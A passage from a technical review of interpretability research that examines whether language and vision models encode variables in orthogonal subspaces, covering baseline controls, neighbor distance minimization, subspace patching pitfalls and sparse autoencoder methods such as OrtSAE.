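| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 70% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33% | 41% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% | 0.1% |

Separate subspaces for six relations, such as eating, owning and visiting, nearly coincided. The largest principal angle between two of them had an average cosine of 0.78 to 0.89, whereas the smallest angle between random subspaces has a cosine of about 0.05. Two further controls make noise and chance unlikely explanations. Estimates of the same change from different sets of words had cosines of about 0.99 with each other. The change from one fact to a second, added to the change from the second to a third, had a cosine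 of 0.97 to 0.99 with the direct change from the first to the third. When Zhou relabelled the positions, that cosine was −0.09.

The subspace also affects the model's answers. For example, adding the vector for "first to second fact" made the model answer a question about the first fact with the content of the second. Such changes worked 84% of the time in Qwen, 54% in Gemma and 36% in Llama, compared with at most 0.01% for random vectors of the same length.

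These results show that different relations share a subspace rather than using separate ones. Zhou looked for separation in lists that combined two people with two relations, such as lists in which Alice and Bob each ate one fruit and carried another. Switching the person and switching the relation changed the activations in directions with cosines of 0.11 to 0.13 between them, which Zhou describes as nearly orthogonal. If every direction in activation space were equally likely, these cosines would be six to eight standard deviations above zero. But if both changes lay entirely in a three-dimensional subspace, a cosine this close to zero would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

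The two changes were not independent. In Qwen, adding both vectors produced the answer for the other person and the other relation 44% of the time, while adding the vector for the joint change did so 69% of the time. The difference between the joint vector and the sum of the other two was more than half as long as the joint vector. Zhou attributes this to the model referring to facts by their place in the list, so the steps from the first fact to the second and from the first to the third need not add up to the step from the first to the fourth.

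### Networks before and after training

An untrained network provides a baseline with the same architecture and inputs. Shai and colleagues used this baseline for their small transformers, which had to track five hidden processes. To find the subspace for one process, they varied its outputs while holding the other four fixed, subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting and applied principal component analysis to what remained. They then computed the overlap between the subspaces for all ten pairs of processes and compared it with the range in randomly initialised networks.

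Training reduced the overlap between the subspaces spanned by each process's two leading directions to far below this range. It is less clear whether these subspaces were closer to orthogonal than random subspaces of the space that the trained network uses. That space has roughly 11 dimensions, and random two-dimensional subspaces of it would have an average overlap of 2/11, or 0.18, compared with 0.02 in the full 120 dimensions.

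Shai and colleagues also count it as evidence of orthogonality when the dimensions of the separate subspaces add up to the dimension of their union, but this requires only that the subspaces be linearly independent. For example, if two equally active directions are 30 degrees apart, principal component analysis assigns 93% of their variance to one component and 7% to the other. Reaching 95% takes two dimensions, as it would if the directions were at right angles, so only the overlap measurements support orthogonality.

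In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared vision models' subspaces for the number of dots in an image and for the proportion of dots that were white. To find the subspace for each quantity, they averaged the activations over the other quantity and used principal component analysis to extract one or two dimensions. In all 12 models, the smallest principal angle between the two subspaces was larger in the trained version than in the untrained version, although none of the models had been trained to count. The trained version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, was also better at choosing the image with the higher proportion of white dots when the other image had more white dots, with 61% accuracy compared with 50% for the untrained version.

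Cho and colleagues then altered the activations of trained models to change the angle by up to 15 degrees in either direction. At larger angles, removing one quantity's subspace did less damage to readings of the other, but the accuracy of newly fitted linear probes hardly changed for either quantity. The reduced damage follows largely from the geometry, since removing a subspace takes away less of any direction that is closer to perpendicular to it. One would expect probe accuracy to change little if suitable probe vectors can separate overlapping features.

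### Random subspaces that match the data

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they record from many neurons at once. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, developed a baseline that accounts for the uneven spread of activity. They trained two monkeys to wait for a signal before reaching for a target, and recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other. Most neurons were active during both preparation and movement.

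For each period, they found the ten directions along which activity varied most. Their alignment index is the variance of the preparatory activity along the ten movement directions, divided by its variance along the ten preparatory directions. The index is 0 if the two subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if they coincide.

To find the chance level, they computed the covariance of the activity over the whole task and used it to draw 10,000 random samples of subspaces, favoring directions with more variance. This can change the baseline a great deal. If the activity of 127 neurons were spread evenly over only 20 dimensions, random ten-dimensional subspaces would have an expected index of 0.5, compared with about 0.08 if it were spread evenly over all 127.

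The measured index was close to zero in both monkeys and significantly below the random values (P < 0.001). It was also below the values from four existing models of motor cortex. Elsayed and colleagues obtained the same result in earlier recordings with more varied reaches. The activity therefore overlapped less than one would expect from the number of dimensions it occupied.

Matching the covariance raises the overlap expected by chance, which makes a test stricter for claims that subspaces overlap but more lenient for claims that they are orthogonal. It is still the more relevant comparison for asking how a network divides the dimensions it uses. The covariance must come from activity comparable to that used to estimate the subspaces. If it included a large average response that the researchers had subtracted before estimating the subspaces, the random subspaces would share that component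 and make the real ones look unusually separate. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this by first subtracting the average over all reaches from the data.

The two subspaces were orthogonal, but activity in one was related to activity in the other. A linear map from two preparatory dimensions predicted activity in four movement dimensions with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. Two random predictors would give an R² of only about 0.29 with eight reach directions. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that activity passes from one subspace to the other just before the movement starts. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* reports similar subspaces in two more monkeys and in a simulated brain circuit that prepares movements efficiently. Orthogonal subspaces can therefore separate successive stages of one computation as well as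 unrelated variables.

### One test with five controls

Suppose a researcher labels several thousand texts by language and by subject area, with five languages and five areas. The differences between the five average activations for each variable span a four-dimensional subspace of a model with 2,048 dimensions, and the overlap between the two subspaces is 0.01. The results of five controls might look like this:

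| Control | Result | False explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random vectors (every direction equally likely) | 0.002 | Any two small subspaces of such a large space are this close to orthogonal |
| Covariance-matched random vectors | 0.08 | The overlap is what the uneven spread of the activations would produce by chance |
| Shuffled labels | 0.05 | The estimation method or the grouping of texts produces the result, whatever the labels mean |
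| Untrained network | 0.30 | The texts and the architecture separate the variables without any training |
| Separate halves of the data | 0.81 between two estimates of the same subspace | Noise hides a larger overlap |

Random subspaces of the full space have an expected overlap of 4/2,048, or about 0.002. The measured overlap between the language and subject subspaces is five times as large, so they are less close to orthogonal than random subspaces. But if the activations have a participation ratio of 50, random subspaces matched to their covariance overlap by about 4/50, or 0.08, which is much more than the language and subject subspaces do.

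For the shuffled control, the researcher reassigns the labels to random texts and estimates both subspaces again. Each text's language and subject labels stay together, which preserves any correlation between them. If the method itself produces low overlap, as grouping vectors by cosine similarity can, the shuffled overlap will also be low. The shuffled overlap here is 0.05, which is what noise spread over about 80 effective dimensions would give. If the noise were spread evenly, fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 would produce an overlap as low as 0.01.

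The untrained network's overlap was 0.30, so training reduced it. If the untrained network's overlap had also been 0.01, the separation could have come from the texts themselves, for example because different languages use different tokens. The researcher should repeat this control with several random starts. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses another baseline, comparing subspaces from independently trained models. Such subspaces have the uneven spread that training produces, but nothing forces their directions to correspond.

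Finally, the researcher estimates each subspace twice, once from each half of the texts. An overlap of 0.81 between the two estimates means that noise has reduced any true overlap between language and subject by only about a fifth, so the true overlap is unlikely to be much above 0.012. With far fewer texts, two estimates of the same subspace might overlap by only 0.1, and a true overlap of 0.1 between language and subject would then add just 0.01 to the measurement. Taking the language subspace from one half and the subject subspace from the other also keeps the same noise from affecting both.

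## Finding subspaces without labels

To test whether language and subject area have separate subspaces, someone must first choose those variables, but a model may use variables that nobody has thought of. Huang and Hahn developed neighbor distance minimization, a method that divides a whole activation space into orthogonal subspaces using only a collection of activations. The method returns orthogonal subspaces even if the network has none, so its results need careful interpretation.

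### How the method works

The method has five steps:

1. Multiply every activation h by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any distances.
2. Cut the coordinates of Rh into blocks, such as the first 32, the next 32 and so on. Each block is a candidate subspace.
3. For each activation and each block, find the other activation whose coordinates in that block are closest.
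4. Adjust R by gradient descent to shorten these distances.
5. At intervals, estimate how much each pair of blocks reveals about each other, and merge the pairs that reveal too much.

If xₙₛ is block s of the rotated activation Rhₙ, and x*ₙₛ is its nearest neighbour in that block, training minimises

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ |xₙₛ − x*ₙₛ|, subject to RᵀR = I

where N is the number of activations. Without the constraint on R, gradient descent could shorten every distance simply by shrinking the space.

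Huang and Hahn explain the idea with a picture in three dimensions. Features A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart in a horizontal plane, and D lies on the vertical axis. Suppose each activation contains D and exactly one of A, B and C, all with random strengths between 0 and 1. If one block is the horizontal plane and the other is the vertical axis, the activations fall on three lines in the plane, where each has a close neighbour. With 1,000 activations, the two average distances add up to about 0.002. If one block instead combines the vertical axis with a horizontal one, A and D vary independently within it, so the activations spread over an area and the total rises to about 0.019.

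The method also has an interpretation in terms of information. The total correlation of a set of blocks is

H(block 1) + … + H(block S) − H(all blocks together)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. Total correlation is zero if the blocks are independent and grows as they reveal more about one another. Rotation does not change the last term, so lowering the entropy of the individual blocks lowers the total correlation. A standard estimate of a block's entropy is the average logarithm of the nearest-neighbour distance, multiplied by the number of dimensions, plus a constant. Shorter distances therefore suggest more independent blocks. The link is loose because the method minimises the distances themselves, without the logarithm or the weighting by dimension.

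Principal component analysis cannot do the same job, because it removes only correlation. In the three-dimensional example, the two horizontal coordinates are uncorrelated by symmetry, but the second is always zero when the first is positive. Splitting the plane into these two coordinates would separate variables that depend heavily on each other.

Gradient descent cannot set the block sizes, so the method starts with small, equal blocks. It estimates the mutual information between each pair of blocks, divides it by the pair's total number of dimensions, and merges pairs above a threshold. Training stops when no pair exceeds the threshold.

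Huang and Hahn first applied the method to toy models trained on mutually exclusive groups of features. With two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, it recovered the groups almost perfectly, as two blocks of six dimensions. It also found the right blocks for four groups in 12 dimensions. Before merging, pairs of blocks from the same group had normalised mutual information of about 0.5, compared with less than 0.03 for all other pairs. In two larger networks, with 160 and 400 features, the result was close but imperfect because the rotation got stuck before separating every group. All four networks had clearly orthogonal groups. Huang and Hahn also trained networks whose groups overlapped, but did not report the method's results for those.

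### Five tests on GPT-2 Small

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Huang and Hahn used GPT-2 Small because earlier researchers had traced how it performs two tasks. GPT-2 Small is a 2019 model from OpenAI with a 768-dimensional residual stream. In the first task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" by detecting the repeated name and avoiding it. In the second, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

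Each test changes one piece of information in 1,000 prompts, such as the order of the two names. Huang and Hahn then patched one subspace at a time, replacing only the part of the activation inside it with its value from the changed prompt. If a single subspace holds the information, patching that subspace should produce nearly all of the effect. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

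G = Σₐ Σ_b |Δₐ − Δ_b| / (2S Σₐ Δₐ)

where Δₐ is the effect of patching subspace a and S is the number of subspaces. G is 0 if all the effects are equal and (S − 1)/S if only one subspace has any effect, which is 0.91 for 11 subspaces. In the test on years, patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points. The next largest effect was 5 points and the other 11 were below 2, which gives a coefficient of 0.72.

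A partition could score well by having one huge subspace that contains everything, or by packing most of the variance into a few small ones. Huang and Hahn therefore also computed the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension, and again after dividing by its variance. The table gives the average of the three versions, with layers counted from zero:

| Information changed | Layer | Neighbor distance minimization | Clustered autoencoder features | Principal components, largest in smallest blocks | Principal components, largest in largest blocks | Random rotation |
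|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Position of repeated name | 6 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Position of repeated name | 8 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Repeated name itself | 8 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Starting year | 9 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average | | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Neighbor distance minimization does much better than principal components and random rotations. Its results are closer to those of sparse autoencoders, and at layer 8 which method does better depends on the version of the coefficient. Before any adjustment, the clustered autoencoder features scored 0.73 for the position of the repeated name and 0.74 for the name itself, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for neighbor distance minimization. They also did better on position after the adjustment for variance,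 scoring 0.54 against 0.38. The subspace with the largest effect in that test contains a few extremely long activations, which probably explains the low adjusted score.

The clustered features are also a somewhat artificial baseline. Sparse autoencoders do not produce orthogonal subspaces, so Huang and Hahn grouped the representation vectors by cosine similarity and built the subspaces one at a time, removing from each whatever overlapped with the earlier ones. Groups processed late may lose much of their content.

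The average of 0.71 is probably somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the best of 24 settings that Huang and Hahn compared on the same five tests. However, the median setting scored 0.63, and 22 of the 24 beat the best result for clustered features. With activations from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, the best setting scored only 0.61. Huang and Hahn suspect that the other dataset, MiniPile, worked better because it is more varied. The partition therefore depends on the sample of text as well as on the network.

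### What the subspaces contain

To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn took an activation and searched about 1.2 million others for those that pointed in nearly the same direction within that subspace. Whatever their texts had in common was taken as its content. For the word "a" in a passage about software being "under a different licence", four subspaces at layer 4 gave four different answers: the current token is "a", the previous token is "under", the position is about 118, and the topic is licences or permission. The contents were mostly consistent across texts. Huang and Hahn interpreted all 11 subspaces at this layer:

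| Content | Subspaces | Dimensions in total |
|---|---|---|
| The last few tokens, in slightly different ways | 5 | 512 |
| Repetition of a token | 1 | 64 |
| Previous token | 1 | 64 |
| Position in the text | 1 | 32 |
| Topic | 1 | 32 |
| Unclear | 2 | 64 |

The previous-token subspace is the best supported of these, because the patching test also identified it. Patching it changed the model's log odds between the names by 3.60, while patching any other subspace changed them by at most 0.03. But five subspaces with similar contents make up two-thirds of the space, so the method isolated a few variables without clearly separating what most of the dimensions encode. The repetition subspace may combine two variables, since it encodes repetition when a fairly rare token has occurred before and the current token otherwise.

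In one of the unclear subspaces, nearly all activations point the same way and differ mainly in length. This subspace may still matter, because one with the same pattern at layer 8 had the largest effect in the test on the position of the repeated name. Huang and Hahn suggest that it may be part of a general signal about which parts of the text to ignore. Such a signal would be hard to recognise from examples of text.

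Blocks can merge but never split, so no subspace can be smaller than a starting block, which had 32 dimensions in GPT-2. A variable with only a few values, such as whether a text is positive or negative, needs one or two dimensions and has to share its block with something else. Huang and Hahn also tried starting with the whole space and repeatedly splitting it, but in preliminary experiments this took longer to train and did no better.

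### Stored knowledge and the text at hand

Huang and Hahn also applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, two larger models that are less well understood. They used prompts that contradict what the model has learned. For example, they told the model that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked for the field of his prize. The model can answer "Physics" from its own knowledge or "Literature" from the prompt.

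They made two altered versions of each prompt. In one, they replaced both mentions of the name with an invented one, so the model has no stored knowledge about it but can still use the false statement in the prompt. In the other, they replaced only the first mention, which keeps the stored knowledge available but breaks the link to the false statement. They then patched one subspace at a time, at every token, with activations from each altered version.

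Before patching, Qwen gave the answer in the prompt about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional subspace with activations that lacked the stored knowledge raised this to 100%. Patching the same subspace with activations from the other version did not change how often the model answered from stored knowledge. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the opposite pattern. Gemma also had subspaces that mattered for only one source of knowledge. In partitions from random rotations and principal components, the two effects tended to rise and fall together.

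These subspaces may hold information that helps the model retrieve the knowledge, such as the fact that a name has occurred before, rather than the knowledge itself. Huang and Hahn also chose the best of several settings for each model, and they had no known circuit to check the results against.

### Right angles by construction

Because R is orthogonal, every partition in these experiments is orthogonal, including those from random rotations. The experiments show that some orthogonal partitions isolate a model's variables much better than others, but not that the model's own boundaries are at right angles.

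For example, the features "about cats" and "cheerful" might occur independently but have the non-orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The probe vectors that read each feature without interference from the other are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which are 127 degrees apart. Rotation preserves this angle, so it cannot align both vectors with perpendicular axes, and at least one block will always contain a mixture of the two features. The method must either merge the blocks or keep two that are not quite independent.

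The merging threshold is easily high enough to allow the second outcome. In the best setting for GPT-2, it was 0.04 nats per dimension. Two 32-dimensional blocks could therefore share about 2.6 nats (3.7 bits) of information without being merged, which is enough to distinguish 13 equally likely values. The method could therefore treat moderately overlapping subspaces as separate.

It would be more informative to run the method on both the original and whitened activations and compare the results. If the groups are independent and their subspaces are linearly independent, whitening makes the subspaces orthogonal whatever their original angles. If the method then found blocks that were much more independent in the whitened activations, this would suggest that the network's original subspaces are not orthogonal. If it did equally well on both, the original subspaces would probably be close to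 orthogonal.

### Searches guided by the model's output

Supervised methods make a similar assumption. In distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, a researcher chooses a variable and collects pairs of prompts that differ in it. Gradient descent then looks for a subspace such that patching it makes the model behave as if the variable had changed. For a single direction v of length 1, patching changes the activation h to

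h + (v·(h′ − h))v

where h′ is the activation for the other prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used this method to find a direction in GPT-2 Small for which of the two names comes first. Patching it after layer 8 changed the model's answer to the wrong name 75% of the time. At the same point in the network, neighbor distance minimization assigned this variable to a subspace of 32 dimensions.

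The formula uses v twice, first to read the difference between the activations and then to write it. But to replace the cat feature without changing cheerfulness, we have to read with the probe vector (1, −0.75) and write with the representation vector (1, 0). If we used (1, 0) for both, we would also copy some of the difference in cheerfulness. Patching along one direction is therefore exact only if the feature's probe and representation vectors are parallel, or if the two prompts don't differ in anything that overlaps with the feature.

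Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, divided the activations of image classifiers into orthogonal blocks without naming any variables. Their guide was how much each block contributes to the score of a chosen class. If the columns of U span a block, a is the activation and c describes how the score responds to it, the block's relevance is

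(Uᵀa)·(Uᵀc)

Training favours blocks that are highly relevant for some images, while keeping the total relevance balanced between blocks. For the class "basketball", four blocks responded to the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball.

To test the separation, Chormai and colleagues removed the image patches that mattered most to each block and measured how quickly the class score fell, with lower values indicating better separation. In one network, the result was 5.97 without a partition, 4.07 with four random blocks and 2.81 with their method. Random blocks gave 60% of the improvement, partly because the test removes patches for all four blocks at each step. Learning the partition from the activations alone, without the network's response, gave 3.20. As with neighbor distance minimization, the learned partition is clearly better than a random one. However, all three methods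 produce orthogonal partitions by design.

### When subspace patching misleads

The evidence from GPT-2 depends on patching, and Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along a direction v can produce the intended change in output even when the network does not use v. This happens when v combines two perpendicular directions. Activations along the first differ between the prompts but do not affect the output, while activations along the second could affect the output but normally stay constant. Patching along v picks up the difference in the first direction and adds it to the second, which changes the output.

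They give an example with a network that copies its input x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. Only the third number carries the signal. But patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input x′ gives

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output becomes x′, just as if the patch had replaced the third number.

Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2. They compared a direction in the hidden units of layer 8's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) with their direction in the residual stream. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Values above 100% mean that the preference reversed on average:

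| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected component | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the component that cannot influence the output is removed, and patching the whole MLP does not help at all. An MLP is especially prone to this because its 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend patching the residual stream, which every earlier component writes to, and checking results by other means.

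Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these directions are facts about the network's geometry, not illusions. They also argue that the test of removing the disconnected component would reject even the third number in the copying network, because the remaining component has only 20% of the effect. But that figure comes from leaving the component at a length of 0.45. Patching a subspace requires a vector of length 1, and at that length the component has the full effect. So does the component that remains of the misleading direction, because only one direction, (0, 2, 1), affects this small network's output, so the example cannot show whether the test works.

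Wu and colleagues have a stronger point about GPT-2, where patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components normally contribute to the prediction, so a single component that shifts the log odds by nearly half is significant.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026) explain more generally why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching everything, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction. This also applies to the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, whose effect (140.7%) exceeded that of the whole stream (123.6%).

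The size of the excess depends on the angle θ between the average change in the activation and the direction that the output responds to. If all pairs of prompts share that direction, the largest effect available to any single direction, relative to the whole activation, is approximately

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, just before the output, this predicts a maximum of 3.14, which corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees. Distributed alignment search reached 3.0. Here the average change acts as a representation vector, and the direction the output responds to acts as a probe vector. Distributed alignment search uses one vector for both, even though they are far from parallel. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of the whole activation instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared. They also tested CDAS, a 2026 variant that matches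 the model's full distribution of next tokens, and showed that it can still fail to match the effect of the whole activation.

Neighbor distance minimization is less prone to this problem because it never uses the model's output to find subspaces. Huang and Hahn also say that they patched only the residual stream and checked the contents of the subspaces separately. They argue that the method would avoid misleading directions anyway. If activations vary along one axis and stay constant along another, two axes at 45 degrees to these would carry the same information as each other, so training would rotate the subspaces away from them.

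This argument is sound for the rotation but weaker for the merging step. The order of two names is one bit of information, well below the 3.7 bits that two 32-dimensional blocks can share in GPT-2. If the rotation got stuck with such a variable split across two blocks, as it sometimes did in the larger toy models, the merging step might not repair the split.

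## What a full decomposition would have to achieve

Any rotation divides an activation space into perpendicular parts, so right angles alone do not show that a method has found the variables a network uses. A decomposition of the whole space would have to do five things:

- account for the whole activation, including the parts that are hard to interpret
- take the number and size of the parts from the network rather than from the researcher's settings
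- give the same parts when researchers repeat the procedure
- allow for related, nested and curved features
- match what the network's weights read from activations and write to them

No current method does all of this. Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards such a decomposition for years, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now favours research that can help with safety sooner, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

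### Accounting for the whole activation

Neighbor distance minimization accounts for every activation exactly, but it left most of the dimensions of GPT-2 Small in subspaces with similar contents.

Sparse autoencoders have the opposite weakness. Many of their units are easy to interpret, but their reconstructions are incomplete. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 65,536 units, about 70 of them active at a time, on two language models. At layer 20, the most accurate type of autoencoder explained 84% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B and 77% in Llama-3-8B.

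The missing part is larger than these percentages suggest. In Gemma, the remainder has 16% of the activation's squared length, which means it has 40% of the length. In Llama, it has 48% of the length. If the 70 active units in Gemma were perpendicular and contributed equally, the remainder could hold 13 more features of the same strength, or a larger number of weaker ones. Variance is also a poor guide to importance, because a feature that barely changes the activation may still determine the next token. It therefore helps to replace activations with their reconstructions and measure how much the model's predictions change, as Korznikov and colleagues also did.

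### Fixing the number of parts

In both methods, the number of parts depends on the researcher's settings. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ask when the activations themselves determine that number.

They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds for a dictionary of M representation vectors, each of length 1. At most K features are active for any text, and none has a negative value. The vectors must also satisfy

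|v₁a₁ + … + v_M a_M| ≥ γ|v|

for some fixed γ above zero and every list of values v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This guarantees that two different descriptions with K features each never give the same activation, because their difference has at most 2K nonzero entries and so cannot add up to zero. Finally, every set of K features must occur together with sufficiently varied strengths.

Peng and colleagues prove that the dictionary is then unique in a strong sense. Any other dictionary that meets the same condition and reproduces every activation exactly faces these limits:

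- It cannot get by with fewer than K active features per text.
- If it also has M vectors and needs at most K at a time, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than M vectors, some text must need at least 2K of them.

They illustrate this with a vocabulary that has a word for "tree by a sidewalk" but none for "tree". Describing a tree on its own would then require that word and a second word for "without the sidewalk".

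None of these conditions requires orthogonality. Two vectors with cosine similarity ρ satisfy the inequality with γ = √(1 − |ρ|), which is 0.63 when ρ = 0.6. In this theory, sparsity makes the dictionary unique. Orthogonality alone would not, because rotating one set of perpendicular axes gives another.

Nobody knows M or K for a real model, so Peng and colleagues also prove a result for dictionaries that are too small. If no feature always appears with another particular feature, a well-trained dictionary of size m approximately recovers every feature whose frequency is at least a constant times the total frequency of all features beyond the m most common. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only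 as the square root of m, although dictionaries recovered many more in simulations. The theory also provides no way to tell when a dictionary is large enough.

### Getting the same parts again

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders learn different features even when only the random seed changes. Their theory predicts that common features should still recur. They tested this on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers.

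They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units and counted two vectors as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70% of the vectors in the 4,096-unit autoencoder had matches in all five larger ones. They also trained 16,384-unit autoencoders on different collections of text, and between 26% and 59% of the vectors matched across collections. For principal components, the share was usually about 1% and at most 15%.

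Chance cannot explain these matches, because a cosine of 0.7 is almost 39 standard deviations from zero for evenly spread vectors in 3,072 dimensions. But two vectors with that cosine are about 45 degrees apart and share only half their squared length, so many of the matched vectors could differ considerably. Stability across collections also falls well short of the requirement, since 41% to 74% of the vectors had no match. It is not yet known whether the residual stream of a language model gives similar results.

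### Penalising overlap between features

Related features cause two common errors in sparse autoencoders. In feature absorption, a general unit, such as one for "starts with E", stays inactive on "elephant" because the unit for "elephant" also represents the first letter. In feature composition, one unit represents a combination such as "red square" instead of "red" and "square" separately. Both errors reduce the number of active units and tend to produce overlapping vectors.

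Korznikov and colleagues therefore added a penalty on overlap. At each training step, OrtSAE divides the units at random into eight groups of 8,192. It finds each unit's largest cosine similarity with another unit in its group, then adds the average square of these values to the loss. The table compares it with BatchTopK, which has no such penalty, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones learn general features. All results are for layer 20 with about 70 active units:

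| Model | Autoencoder | Variance explained | Average cosine with nearest vector | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |
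| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

OrtSAE roughly halved absorption and lowered composition by about 31% compared with BatchTopK, while explaining only 0.7 percentage points less variance. At layer 12 of Gemma, absorption fell by 65% and composition by 15%.

The fall in composition is weak evidence of better features. Korznikov and colleagues measured composition by training a second autoencoder to rebuild each representation vector from four parts and recording how much variance it explained. Vectors that overlap less are harder to build from shared parts, so the penalty on overlap lowers this score almost automatically. The second autoencoder also had a quarter as many units as the first, so it could score about 0.25 by copying a quarter of the vectors, even if the vectors had nothing in common. OrtSAE's scores of 0.34 and 0.32 are not far above that baseline.

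The absorption test is more convincing because it checks whether units are active on the right words. Matryoshka did even better on it, though it explained less variance. OrtSAE was also better than BatchTopK at removing misleading associations, such as using gender to predict a profession. But it was no better at changing one attribute of an entity without changing others, and that ability is the main practical reason for wanting orthogonal features.

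### Whether the penalty hides real overlap

Some of the overlap that OrtSAE removes comes from the autoencoder rather than the network, so removing it would improve the description. Peng and colleagues took vectors from a 2,048-unit autoencoder and expressed them as combinations of vectors from their largest one. The vector for texts starting with "ab" was 0.85 times the largest autoencoder's "ab" vector plus 0.36 times its "a" vector. The vector for "ap" was 0.84 times "ap" plus 0.34 times "a". Even if the three vectors from the largest autoencoder were perpendicular, these two combinations would have a dot product of 0.36 × 0.34, or 0.12, because both include "a".

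When one feature is nested in another, the activations may not determine the angle between them at all. Suppose feature 2 is active only when feature 1 is active, as "mammal" implies "animal". Peng and colleagues point out that, for any λ of zero or more,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

Both sides give the same activation and have the same features active on the same texts. If a₁ is (1, 0) and a₂ is (0.6, 0.8), they are 53 degrees apart. Setting λ to 0.6 changes the second vector to (0, 0.8), which is perpendicular to the first, and setting it to 1.2 puts them 127 degrees apart. An autoencoder designed to favor right angles gives the perpendicular version, but this is a convention and doesn't show how the network arranges its features.

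The penalty hides real overlap between features that occur independently. If "about cats" is (1, 0) and "cheerful" is (0.6, 0.8), a perpendicular dictionary might contain (1, 0) and (0, 1). A cheerful text that isn't about cats then activates the cat unit at 0.6 and the other unit at 0.8. The overlap now appears in the unit values instead of the vectors, and the dictionary needs two active units to describe a single feature.

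Reconstruction alone hardly distinguishes these cases, because two dictionaries with very different angles can describe the same activations almost equally well. In Gemma, OrtSAE lowered the average cosine between each vector and its nearest neighbor from 0.354 to 0.112, but the variance explained changed by only 0.007. If the 65,536 vectors were random, this average would be about 0.09 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. OrtSAE's vectors are close to this value because of how they were trained, so their near-orthogonality is not evidence about Gemma.

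### Right angles only between levels

Matching pursuit is one way to allow more overlap. The algorithm selects the vector with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts the activation's component along that vector, and repeats on the remainder. The remainder is always perpendicular to the vector just selected. A sparse autoencoder that uses matching pursuit therefore favours near-orthogonality between successive levels of a description, such as "animal" and the refinement that narrows it to "mammal", while vectors for alternatives at the same level can overlap.

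For example, let "animal" be (1, 0, 0), and let the refinements for "mammal" and "bird" be (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, −0.6). Both refinements are perpendicular to "animal", but their cosine similarity is 0.28. OrtSAE would penalise this overlap. Matching pursuit can select "animal" and then either refinement without any error.

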